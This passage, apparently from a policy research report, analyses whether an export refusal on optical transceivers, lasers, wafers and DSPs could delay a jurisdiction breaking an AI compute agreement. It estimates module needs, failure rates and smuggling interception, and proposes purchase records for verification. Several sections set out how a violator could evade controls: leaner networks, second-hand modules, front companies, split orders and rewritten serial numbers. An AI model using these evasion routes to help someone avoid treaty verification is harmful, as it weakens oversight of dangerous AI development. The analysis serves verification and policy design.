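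Cisco (2026) publishes a two-tier design for 1,152 Nvidia GPUs with 800 gigabits per second each. It lists 1,152 modules in the servers, 1,152 at the switch end of the same links and 2,304 between switches, for a total of 4,608, or four per GPU. Nvidia's *Major Components* lists 2,044 modules of 800G for a two-tier cluster of 1,016 GPUs with 400 gigabits per second each, while the formula gives 2,032.

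The formula undercounts modules when some of them use only half their capacity. In a cheaper version of Cisco's design, each GPU uses only half of its 800G module, and the cluster needs 2.5 modules per GPU instead of two. The figures in NVIDIA's *Major Components* for the newer Rubin generation also work out to about 2.5 modules per GPU, because the modules in the servers have half the capacity of those in the switches.

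The formula also leaves out the separate networks for storage and management. In Cisco's full parts list, these networks add about 0.8 of an 800G module and 0.7 of a slower module per GPU. At that ratio, a haven with 100,000 accelerators would need another 157,000 modules, though it could use slow or second-hand ones for much of this traffic.

The number of tiers depends on how many ports each switch has. Patel and colleagues give the maximum number of accelerators a network can connect as 2 × (k/2)^t, where k is the number of ports per switch and t is the number of tiers. Switches with 64 ports of 800 gigabits can connect 2,048 accelerators in two tiers and 65,536 in three. Newer switches with 128 such ports can connect 8,192 in two tiers and 524,288 in three. A cluster of 100,000 would need three tiers of the newer switches or four tiers of the older ones.

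### Two large havens and a small one

The table applies the formula to havens with three tiers of switches, 800 gigabits per accelerator and 800G modules. All its figures are calculated, using Cignal AI's reported shipments for 2025 (42 million modules) and TrendForce's forecast of laser capacity for 2026 (50.7 million a month).

| | 10,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | 60,000 | 600,000 |
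| Share of world shipments in 2025 | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| EMLs, at eight per module | 480,000 | 4.8 million |
| Share of one month's laser capacity in 2026 | 0.9% | 9.5% |

The haven's share of module shipments shrinks each year as the industry grows. Lightwave reported a rate of nearly 20 million modules a quarter for early 2026. At that rate, makers would ship 600,000 in under three days. With four tiers of older switches, the larger haven would need 800,000, still less than 2% of the 2025 total.

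The laser comparison understates the share of EML capacity the haven would need, because TrendForce's capacity figure also includes CW lasers. But if the haven bought 600,000 silicon photonics modules instead, they would need at most 2.4 million CW lasers, about a seventh of the number of data-centre lasers Yuanjie sold in 2025.

Price would be a minor obstacle. Patel and colleagues estimate that the network accounts for 15% of the cost of a three-tier cluster built with Nvidia's GB300 racks, and that optical modules account for 60% of the network's cost when the buyer chooses Nvidia's own, relatively expensive ones. Modules are therefore about 9% of the cluster's cost, so a haven that had to pay twice the normal price for them would spend about 9% more on its cluster.

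A haven could break the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues with far fewer accelerators. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs with two tiers of switches and 400 gigabits per second per GPU. By the formula, it would need 8,192 modules of 400G if every link were optical, about 0.02% of world shipments in 2025. During training, each GPU averaged 385 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the cluster would pass the proposed limit of 10^24 operations in about 15 days.

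### Fewer tiers

Removing a tier of switches from a three-tier network saves a third of the modules. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) explains how OpenAI and Microsoft do this in their largest training clusters. In one version, they split each GPU's 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit connections, one to each of eight separate networks, called planes. A switch with 64 ports of 800 gigabits can instead serve as one with 512 ports of 100 gigabits, so two tiers of these switches can connect 131,072 GPUs.

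Araujo and colleagues calculate that this arrangement needs two-thirds of the optics and three-fifths of the switches of a three-tier network. The formula also gives a one-third saving in modules, from six per accelerator to four, which would cut the larger haven's order from 600,000 to 400,000.

The best test of whether planes slow training comes from DeepSeek, whose engineers rearranged the network of their 2,048 GPUs to compare the two layouts. Training the same model, the cluster processed 272.80 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day with planes and 272.52 billion with a single network. The difference is within the measurement error, so splitting the network did not measurably slow training. A cluster of that size needs only two tiers either way, however, so the test doesn't measure the effect of removing a tier.

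When one accelerator's traffic is split across planes, pieces of a message arrive out of order, so the network cards must be able to put each piece in the right place. Araujo and colleagues released their method under an open licence, but the cards they used come from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all American companies.

DeepSeek found a simpler way that works with ordinary network cards. Each of the eight GPUs in a server has its own card, connected to a separate plane, and traffic changes planes by passing between GPUs inside a server. With 64-port switches, this layout can connect 16,384 GPUs in two tiers, enough for the haven with 10,000 GPUs.

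### Copper cable

A haven could also use copper cables between the accelerators and the first switches. This removes one layer of optical links, so a three-tier network needs four modules per accelerator instead of six, and a two-tier network needs two instead of four. The links keep their full bandwidth, so training should not slow down much.

Copper's reach is so short that the first switches must be in the same rack as the accelerators or in the next one. Many AI clusters instead connect GPUs that have the same position in different servers to the same switch. *SHIFT* (2025) points out that these layouts need optical fibre even for the first link. A haven that used copper for that link would have to pass more traffic between GPUs inside each rack.

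A large haven would struggle to combine copper with the flattest networks. In the OpenAI and Microsoft design for 131,072 GPUs, each first-tier switch connects to 256 GPUs, which would fill more than three racks of 72, so copper would not reach them all. The haven would have to choose between a three-tier network with copper and a two-tier network with fibre, and either would take 400,000 modules.

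Switches can also connect directly to one another instead of through an upper tier. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) estimates that such a network for about 65,000 network cards would cost 28% less per card than a two-tier network with planes, and even less if copper cables connected the cards to the first switch. The estimate doesn't cover training speed.

Huawei has gone furthest in replacing optical links with copper. In its *UB-Mesh* (2025) design, copper cables connect the 64 accelerators in each rack directly to one another. Longer copper cables with signal-boosting chips join 16 racks, so 1,024 accelerators can communicate without optical links. Huawei's engineers calculate that the design uses 93% fewer optical modules than a conventional switched network. In their simulations of large clusters, calibrated on prototype hardware, wiring the racks this way kept training speed within 7% of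 a fully switched arrangement.

The 93% saving does not apply to the 600,000 modules calculated above, because Huawei measured it against a network that is much larger relative to its cluster. That network makes up 67% of the system's cost, compared with the 15% that Patel and colleagues give for Nvidia's racks. The design also needs accelerators that can forward each other's traffic, so a haven would have to buy Huawei's chips.

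### Less bandwidth between racks

A haven that gave each accelerator 400 gigabits per second instead of 800 would need half as many modules. The performance loss seems to be small as long as the accelerators inside each rack have fast connections, because software can then keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack and off the network between racks.

Huawei's engineers simulated training on about 8,000 accelerators with different amounts of bandwidth between racks. Halving the bandwidth slowed training by about 0.4% when the model processed 8,000 to 32,000 tokens at a time. For 64,000 tokens or more, they started from a higher bandwidth, and halving it slowed training by about 1.8%. Even the larger slowdown would add less than two days to a three-month training run.

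These are results for Huawei's own design, and clusters with smaller fast groups would probably lose more. DeepSeek's H800 GPUs, for example, work in groups of only eight, and American export rules had forced Nvidia to cut the speed of the links inside each group by more than half. DeepSeek adapted its model to this network. Much of the model consists of "experts", and only a few of them process each token. DeepSeek picks each token's experts from at most four servers, which can halve the traffic between servers in its example of a model spread over eight. It also sends some of the data in a less precise number format, which halves the volume of that data.

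A haven could instead keep full bandwidth to the first switches and use fewer links above them. Cisco does this in the storage network of its 1,152-GPU design, where each first-tier switch has 72 links down and 36 up. In a three-tier training network with half the usual capacity above the first tier, each accelerator would need four modules instead of six. The haven could use even fewer links if its training methods needed little communication between sites.

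The table compares these options for a haven with 100,000 accelerators and 800G modules. The module counts are calculated.

| Network | Modules per accelerator | Total modules | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, all optical | 6 | 600,000 | Baseline |
| Three tiers, copper to the first switch | 4 | 400,000 | Probably small, not measured |
| Two tiers with planes | 4 | 400,000 | None detectable from planes at DeepSeek |
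| Two tiers with planes, 400 gigabits per accelerator | 2 | 200,000 | About 0.4 to 1.9% in Huawei's simulations |

### Older, short-reach and second-hand modules

A haven doesn't need 800G modules. Two 400G modules carry as much as one 800G module, so a haven with enough switch ports could use 400G modules instead without slowing its training. Cignal AI reports that the fast modules shipped in 2025 were split between the two types. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 400,000 of the 400G modules with two tiers of switches and 400 gigabits per second per accelerator, or 1.2 million with three tiers and the full 800 gigabits.

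Short-reach modules don't need EML or CW lasers, because they use VCSELs, which are built on gallium arsenide instead of indium phosphide. NVIDIA's design for 1,016 GPUs uses short-reach modules and multimode fibre for the whole training network, so they are an ordinary commercial choice.

Distance is the main limit on short-reach modules, since they carry as much data as long-reach ones of the same rating. At 100 gigabits per lane, the IEEE standards rate them for 50 to 100 metres, depending on the type, though some VCSEL links can go further. A haven with 10,000 accelerators, in about 140 racks of 72, could probably wire its entire network with short-reach modules if it placed the switches centrally. A haven ten times larger would probably need longer-reach modules for some links between switches, but could still use short-reach ones for the first layer. Most short-reach modules still contain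 a DSP.

Second-hand modules could supply much of the rest. Going by Cignal AI's growth rate, makers shipped at most about 23 million fast modules in 2024. Cloud companies will remove many of them as they upgrade. The 400,000 modules of 400G in the example above would equal less than 2% of that year's shipments.

A used module that works is as fast as a new one, but used modules would need more testing and fail more often, because their lasers have aged and their optical surfaces may be dirty. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in new AI clusters a non-negligible share of optical cables malfunction, for example because construction dust gets into the connectors. A haven would be wise to order more modules than the formula gives.

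### How often modules fail

Published failure rates differ by a factor of about thirty. The lowest is from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which reports that 0.057% of the links between network cards and first switches at the Chinese cloud company Alibaba fail each month, or about 0.7% a year. Huawei's engineers estimate that optical cables in a conventional cluster of about 8,000 accelerators would fail 574 times a year, or about seven times per 100 accelerators.

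The highest failure rate is based on an assumed link lifetime, used to illustrate the problem. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably fail for the first time within half an hour. The arithmetic is correct, since 100,000 links with that lifetime would produce a failure about every 26 minutes.

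The rates probably also count different events. Some link failures don't use up a module, because the link recovers after a moment (a "flap") or an operator repairs it by cleaning a connector. Alibaba's rate is the best starting point because it is the only one of the three measured in production. However, Alibaba measured slower links than the 800G ones in the newest clusters, so a haven's modules could fail more often.

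In Meta's side-by-side tests, co-packaged optics ran about five times as long between failures as plug-in modules, according to Converge Digest. The ratio is uncertain because the plug-in modules had run for only about two million hours in total, equivalent to 230 modules running for a year. Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, said that a failed plug-in module may take down only one link, which the network can easily route around.

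### What failures cost in training time

Optics cause only a small part of the interruptions in AI training. SHIFT reports that Alibaba attributes 6.7% of all its training failures to optics and another 9.1% to network cards. Most of the rest are unrelated to the network, so a haven would have to cope with frequent interruptions even if its modules never failed.

Each failure wastes more computing time in a larger job. Huawei's engineers expect a network failure every 13.8 hours in a conventional cluster of about 8,000 accelerators, and assume that each takes 75 minutes to repair, which leaves the cluster available 91.6% of the time. At the same failure rate per accelerator, a cluster of 2,048 would have a network failure about every 55 hours, which is a nuisance but not a serious obstacle.

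A single job on 100,000 accelerators would have a failure about every 68 minutes, which is less time than the repair takes. If every failure stopped the job, it would run less than half the time. Huawei's engineers say their monitoring tools can locate a fault within 10 minutes and move the work within another three. At that speed, the job would run about 84% of the time.

Networks with planes avoid most of these stops. Araujo and colleagues describe a switch module that malfunctioned during a training job on 50,000 GPUs, making its four links drop in and out. The job slowed by about 25% for a minute and then recovered, and no accelerator had to leave it. A fault in the module on an accelerator's own network card could still stop the job, since all of the card's connections ran through that module, but this was rare. For a haven with 100,000 accelerators, software that routes around failures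 would probably save more time than a large store of spare modules. The haven could also divide its accelerators among several smaller jobs.

### How long a stockpile would last

Suppose a haven with 100,000 accelerators has 600,000 modules in use on 300,000 links, and keeps 30,000 spares, or 5% extra. If each failure uses one spare, the stock would last as follows, with totals calculated from the failure rates above.

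| Failure rate | Failures a year | Time until the spares run out |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's measured rate, applied to every link | About 2,050 | About 15 years |
| Huawei's estimate for a conventional network | About 7,000 | About 4 years |
| Average link life of five years | 60,000 | 6 months |

Lasers wear out, so the failure rate would rise with age and the 15-year figure is not a forecast. But even four years is much longer than a training run of a few months. The six-month figure is based on the assumed five-year link life and counts every link failure as a dead module. Even then, a haven could buy enough spares for two years by adding 120,000 modules, or 20%, to its order.

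The network would also keep working after the spares ran out. A haven that replaced nothing would lose about 3% of its links in five years at Alibaba's rate, and about 12% at Huawei's. Khashab and colleagues found that losing 10% of the links between switches increased network delays by 7% and reduced capacity roughly in proportion to the missing links. The losses would matter most where they cut off an accelerator, but the haven could move working modules there from less important links between switches. It could also reuse the module at the other end of a failed link, which usually still works.

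A haven would need more than spares to expand, because every additional 10,000 accelerators would require another 20,000 to 60,000 modules, depending on the network. A haven that expected a cut-off could buy these in advance, since a full second set of modules would add only about 9% to the cost of its first cluster. A cut-off would therefore do the most damage if it came before the haven had placed its main order.

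## Would denying any link stop a haven?

Withholding optics would seriously delay a compute haven only if the United States, Japan and China all refused to sell and the haven had its accelerators but not yet the modules to connect them. Otherwise, either a supplier outside the coalition could fill the order or the haven would already have a working network.

No published work seems to address this question for havens. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. Several would limit the bandwidth of accelerators at monitored sites, and the one by Scher and colleagues would control exports of some non-AI chips, but none lists a control on optical modules or their parts. The conclusions about leverage here are therefore inferences from evidence on trade, smuggling and network design.

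For a refusal to stop the forbidden work, all of these premises must hold:

1. The haven has accelerators or can get them.
2. It needs the link.
3. The coalition can make every capable supplier refuse.
4. The coalition can catch diverted goods, even if the haven needs only 1 or 2% of world output.
5. The haven cannot replace the link in time.
6. The coalition can bear the cost.

The last five premises are the tests for usable leverage, applied to a haven. The premise about accelerators comes first because a haven without them has nothing to connect, and a coalition that can keep accelerators out does not need to withhold optics.

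### Accelerators without a network

A haven could plausibly get tens of thousands of accelerators despite export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. China is a larger and richer buyer than most havens would be, but a haven that obtained a tenth as much would have 66,000 H100-equivalents.

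Such a haven's need for new modules would depend on how it got its chips. A jurisdiction that hosted commercial data centres before it broke with the agreement would already have modules in its switches, so a refusal to supply more would affect it only as they failed or as it expanded. A haven that relied on smugglers would be more exposed, because it would have to buy its networking equipment separately if it built up its stock of chips in small lots. Epoch AI cites a Chinese vendor whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

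But that haven would also have a smuggling route. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, and the 600,000 modules for a full-speed network would cost at most $270 million. Smugglers who can move accelerators, which are more expensive and closely watched, can probably move modules too. Evidence that a haven can get accelerators is therefore usually evidence that it can get modules. The main exception is a haven that bought its accelerators legally before the agreement and kept them in small, unconnected groups.

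### What a haven could do with copper alone

The need for optics depends on how much computation the agreement allows. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits that four of the proposals set for a single training run. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 operations, another group 10^25, and the remaining two 10^27.

At the lowest limit, 10^24 operations, a haven could break the agreement with no optical modules in its training network, because copper cables connect the 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's racks. If each GPU ran at the 385 trillion operations a second that DeepSeek measured on its H800s, the rack would pass the limit in about 14 months. A rack of Nvidia's newer B200s would take less than six months, since Epoch AI's figures count a B200 as roughly 2.5 H100s, and an H800 computes about as fast as an H100.

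The same rack would need more than 400 years to reach 10^27 operations, but 100,000 B200s could do it in about four months. Withholding optics therefore suits an agreement that allows large training runs and forbids only much larger ones.

The haven has even less need for any particular part. Short-reach modules use lasers made without indium phosphide, and linear modules have no DSP.

### Who would have to refuse

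The table combines the market shares from earlier sections for three possible coalitions. It counts module and laser makers by nationality and treats AXT's wafers as Chinese because they must clear Chinese customs.

| Link | United States, Japan and China | United States and Japan | China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, by revenue | At least 83% | At least 23% | About 60% |
| Fast EMLs | At least 95% | About 95% | Close to zero |
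| CW lasers | About 90% | About 70% | 24% |
| Indium phosphide wafers | At least 91% | About 55% | At least 36% |
| DSPs | Nearly all | Nearly all | Close to zero |

If all three states took part, makers elsewhere, such as those in Taiwan, would account for at most 17% of module revenue. The larger haven would need 1.4% of world output, about a twelfth of what those makers supply, so the three governments could not quite stop it by themselves. But most of those makers buy American DSPs and American or Japanese lasers, so the United States and Japan could put pressure on them. The coalition would also need Thailand's help with the modules assembled there.

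A coalition without China could not cut off a haven's supply of modules. Chinese makers shipped about 28 million fast modules in 2025 and could fill the larger haven's order with about 2% of that. DSPs would be the only part they could not readily get at home, and they could use existing stocks or switch to linear modules.

China would probably act alone only if Washington tolerated the haven, perhaps because American companies ran it. The haven could then buy from makers outside China. The 600,000 modules it would need equal about 4% of what those makers shipped in 2025, though it might have to pay extra or wait because the leading makers have more orders than they can fill.

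### Conditions on resale

A haven that makes no modules does not buy lasers, wafers or DSPs, so refusing to sell it these parts would have no direct effect. The coalition would have to sell the parts to module makers on condition that no finished module reaches the haven. For wafers, the condition would have to pass from the wafer maker to the laser maker, then to the module maker, and finally to any distributor. Most of the module makers are Chinese, so the embargo would depend on Chinese companies enforcing it.

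Exporters already use conditions of this kind for goods that Russia wants for its weapons. The *Common High Priority List* (2024), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) developed with the European Union, Japan and Britain, covers 50 such items. BIS advises exporters to get written assurances from customers in countries that have not joined the controls. Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2023) shows that this guidance covers customs heading 8517.62, which includes optical transceivers. But the assurances have not stopped the trade, and Fortune (2026) reports that everyday microcontrollers still reach Russia.

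Innolight would probably not risk its supply of lasers and DSPs for a $270 million order, which is about 6% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. For Crealights, a smaller maker that sells mainly in China, the same order would equal at least four-fifths of its 2025 sales.

China's cooperation would therefore matter more than the wording of the contracts. If China joined the coalition, it could write the condition into Chinese law and punish firms that broke it. If it stayed out, it could forbid its firms to comply, or do nothing when a small maker sold to a front company.

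Inspectors would have trouble checking compliance by counting parts. The haven's modules would contain at most 1.5 to 3% of the CW lasers Innolight would need in a year at full capacity, and ordinary factory waste could hide that many. DSPs are easier to count because most modules contain exactly one. An unexplained 600,000 DSPs would be hard to notice among the industry's nearly 50 million 800G DSPs a year, but easy to notice in a small maker's accounts.

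Distributors are another gap. Yuanjie, the Chinese laser maker, warns investors that it may not detect distributors that break their agreements, even though it has a commercial interest in doing so. A haven's suppliers might have no such interest.

Beijing could also attach resale conditions of its own. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge, told Reuters that China can "slow or condition" exports of the materials for optical parts, as Creamer Media reports. It could, for example, license exports of AXT's wafers only to laser makers that promise to keep their products out of a haven. But those laser makers could use Japanese wafers for the haven's orders and Chinese wafers for everything else.

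### Catching diverted modules

The published smuggling cases involve accelerators and the servers that contain them. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 includes no shipment of loose optical modules, and no other published case seems to involve one. Most buyers can order modules legally, so the lack of cases is probably weak evidence of how hard they are to smuggle. The server cases are the best available guide to that, though some are still only allegations.

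Customs officers sometimes catch diverted servers. In June 2026, Malaysian officers found 72 AI servers worth 52.9 million ringgit in a warehouse at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). The shippers had declared them as "computer components". In October, officers found 30 more, worth about $12.2 million and falsely declared as electric components (Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026)). Customs officers linked at least five cases to one syndicate, and the seizures totalled more than 100 million ringgit (about $24 million), according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*.

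These seizures are small compared with the suspected trade. In the largest American case, the Justice Department charged three people over the diversion of AI servers to China. Epoch AI values the servers at $2.5 billion, roughly 100 times what the Malaysian officers seized. It assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power is ever detected (range 10 to 80%). The share intercepted is lower, because investigators often learn of earlier shipments only after catching a repeat offender.

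Investigators would have three main ways to trace a module, all with weaknesses.

A switch can normally read a module's maker, part number and serial number from the module's memory. Inspectors can use these details only if they can reach the module or the switch. Resellers can also rewrite the memory, and some do so legitimately to make a module work with another brand's switch. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the defendants in the $2.5 billion smuggling case allegedly set up dummy servers with false serial numbers before inspections.

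Distributors' sales records may show only the first buyer. Arnold & Porter (2025) describes a network that allegedly moved $160 million of Nvidia chips out of the United States through straw buyers, who purchase on someone else's behalf, and then rebranded the goods.

A customs officer who sees only the international heading for optical transceivers, 8517.62, cannot tell an AI module from office equipment. The heading also covers switches and routers, and American officers have used it even for copper cables with module-style ends. Within that heading, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of optical transceivers from China* (2018) put 10-gigabit and 100-gigabit modules in the same category.

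Chinese trade statistics list transceivers separately but miss much of the trade. The Business Times' *US ban on Chinese AI components unlikely to dent export engine* (2026) reports that China exported $61.6 million of them to the United States in June 2026, or 8.7% of its worldwide shipments, which implies a total of about $710 million. Innolight and Eoptolink together averaged nearly $1.7 billion of revenue a month in the first nine months of the year, almost all from customers outside China. Even if they had made every module China exported, more than half of their foreign sales would be missing from the figures, presumably because most of those modules shipped from Thailand.

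Malaysia, which was building new data centres, received $260 million of Chinese transceivers that month, more than any other country and almost as much as the larger haven's entire order. Spread over a year, the larger haven's order would add less than 9% to Malaysia's transceiver imports from China, and the smaller haven's less than 1%.

A haven could also make up for seizures by ordering more modules. If customs officers intercept a fraction p of them, the haven must order 1/(1 − p) times as many as it needs. At an interception rate of 25%, the larger haven would order 800,000 modules instead of 600,000 and spend $90 million more. At 80%, it would have to order three million modules, which would cost about $1.35 billion and equal 7% of world shipments in 2025. That would be a serious obstacle, but nothing in the record of server smuggling suggests that customs officers could intercept 80%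 of modules.

### Time and cost

Even if diversion failed, the haven could cut its order to 200,000 modules by using a leaner network, or buy second-hand modules, but it could not make its own in time. Its ability to cope would depend mainly on what it had bought before the refusal. A haven with a full set of modules and some spares could probably run for years, while one with no modules might be delayed by months.

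Refusing a $270 million order would directly cost the industry only about 3.5% of what it earned from data-centre components in the first quarter of 2026. Enforcement could be a much larger burden. If every module needed a licence, honest buyers might face delays like those that followed China's rule on indium phosphide. The coalition could reduce this burden by exempting the largest cloud companies, since five customers provide about four-fifths of Innolight's revenue.

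Forcing Beijing to take part would be the option that hurts the coalition most. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, warns that losing new Chinese modules too soon could leave GPUs idle, and most of those GPUs would be in the coalition's own data centres.

### Results by link and coalition

The table gives a verdict for a haven that wants 100,000 accelerators and has not yet bought its modules.

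| Link | United States, Japan and China | United States and Japan | China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | Could delay it by months. The three states could block most new modules but not used ones. | No. Chinese makers could fill the order with about 2% of a year's output. | No. Makers elsewhere shipped at least 14 million fast modules in 2025. |
| Lasers | Helps a little. Laser makers could cut off module makers that supplied the haven. | No. Yuanjie sold seven times as many CW lasers in 2025 as the order would need. | No. American and Japanese firms lead in both kinds of laser. |
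| Indium phosphide wafers | No. The order would need only about 4,000 three-inch wafers, too few to trace. | No. Chinese laser makers can buy wafers made in China. | No. Japanese firms supply more than half of the world's wafers. |
| DSPs | Helps a little. Marvell and Broadcom could cut off makers that supplied the haven, but linear modules need no DSP. | Might slow it a little. The haven would have to rely on linear modules or existing stocks. | No. American companies design nearly all of them. |

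A haven with 10,000 accelerators would need a tenth as many modules, so even a joint refusal would probably delay it only briefly. If a haven already had its modules, every answer in the table would be "no" for at least the first few years.

### The best case for refusing

Suppose an agreement forbids only very large training runs, and a haven has gathered 100,000 accelerators in small lots. The United States, Japan and China all stop selling modules to the haven before it places its main order. American and Japanese companies stop supplying any module maker in Taiwan or elsewhere that sells to the haven, and Thai customs officers cooperate.

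The haven would then have to collect at least 200,000 modules from used stock, distributors and front companies. The modules would probably be of mixed types and uneven quality, so the haven would have to spend time testing them. Investigators would also have a second set of purchases to notice. If they had a one-in-four chance of noticing the accelerator purchases and an independent one-in-four chance of noticing the module purchases, they would notice at least one 44% of the time, compared with 25% for accelerators alone. The gain would be smaller if the same brokers handled both, because the two chances would not be independent.

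A delay of several months could be valuable, because it would give the coalition's diplomatic pressure and sanctions more time to work.

A refusal would also limit the haven's growth, since every accelerator it added would need more modules. Waiting for the existing modules to wear out would achieve much less.

### Why it would probably fail

The case against refusing to sell optics is stronger, mainly because a refusal works only if China joins, and a coalition that included China would have better tools. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need. If it worked with Taiwan and South Korea, such a coalition could track every new accelerator from the factory to its data centre. A refusal to sell optics would then matter only for accelerators that had already escaped tracking,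 and many of those would already have a network.

Even accelerators may be a weaker chokepoint than they seem. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the view of American chips as a permanent chokepoint for AI is outdated, partly because fast-growing demand makes export controls hard to enforce. Optical modules would be even harder to control, since more companies make them, they cost far less, and many more buyers have legitimate uses for them.

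A refusal could also make the haven harder to watch. While it can buy modules openly, suppliers know roughly how many it has. If they refuse, it has a strong reason to order through front companies in countries where demand is already growing.

### Purchase records as a means of detection

The coalition might therefore gain more from watching module sales than from trying to stop them. Stopping sales requires every capable supplier to refuse, whereas one report of a suspicious order from a supplier, distributor or customs officer can be enough to find a cluster. Sales records are most useful when a member hides a cluster in breach of the agreement. If a haven operates openly, the records can still help the coalition estimate how large its cluster is and when it might be ready.

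Researchers have proposed similar checks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of data-centre equipment to find undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that governments check customs data for unusual movements of key components. Neither discusses optical modules in particular.

Better records would help most in finding the data centres that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one satellite method found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. They judge that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might stay hidden if their owners tried hard enough. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that it is easier to hide a data centre in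 an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed or in a mine, because the equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments. Sellers and carriers would still have records of those shipments.

Inspectors could use module orders to estimate a cluster's size. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators needs roughly 20,000 to 60,000 modules, so an order for 60,000 suggests 10,000 to 30,000 accelerators. The estimate is loose, but the buyer should be able to show inspectors a matching data centre or resale contract. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and inspectors could check that many against suppliers' records. Orders for a cluster of 1,000 accelerators would be much harder to separate from ordinary business, since tens of thousands of smaller data centres also buy network equipment.

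Investigators have already learned a good deal from comparing records. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters found in procurement documents that four Chinese universities had bought servers with restricted AI chips, though not how they had obtained them. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not prove that the uncounted GPUs went to China, but investigators learned from it where to look.

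Module records would be useful mainly where records for AI chips are incomplete. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips, because rogue data centres are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for even after further work. A million chips in working clusters would need about four million modules, at four per chip, and the module makers' sales records could help show where those modules went.

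A careful violator could get around supplier reporting by buying second-hand modules, using copper where possible, splitting its orders among many firms or buying from a maker that does not report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists information from data-centre suppliers as a supplementary check because a determined state can avoid it. But avoiding one check can expose a violator to another. The paper gives the example of a state that hides a data centre underwater and must hire one of the few companies that can build it, whose staff might then inform on the project. Similarly, a violator that bought modules through a dozen front companies would have to trust the employees of all of them.
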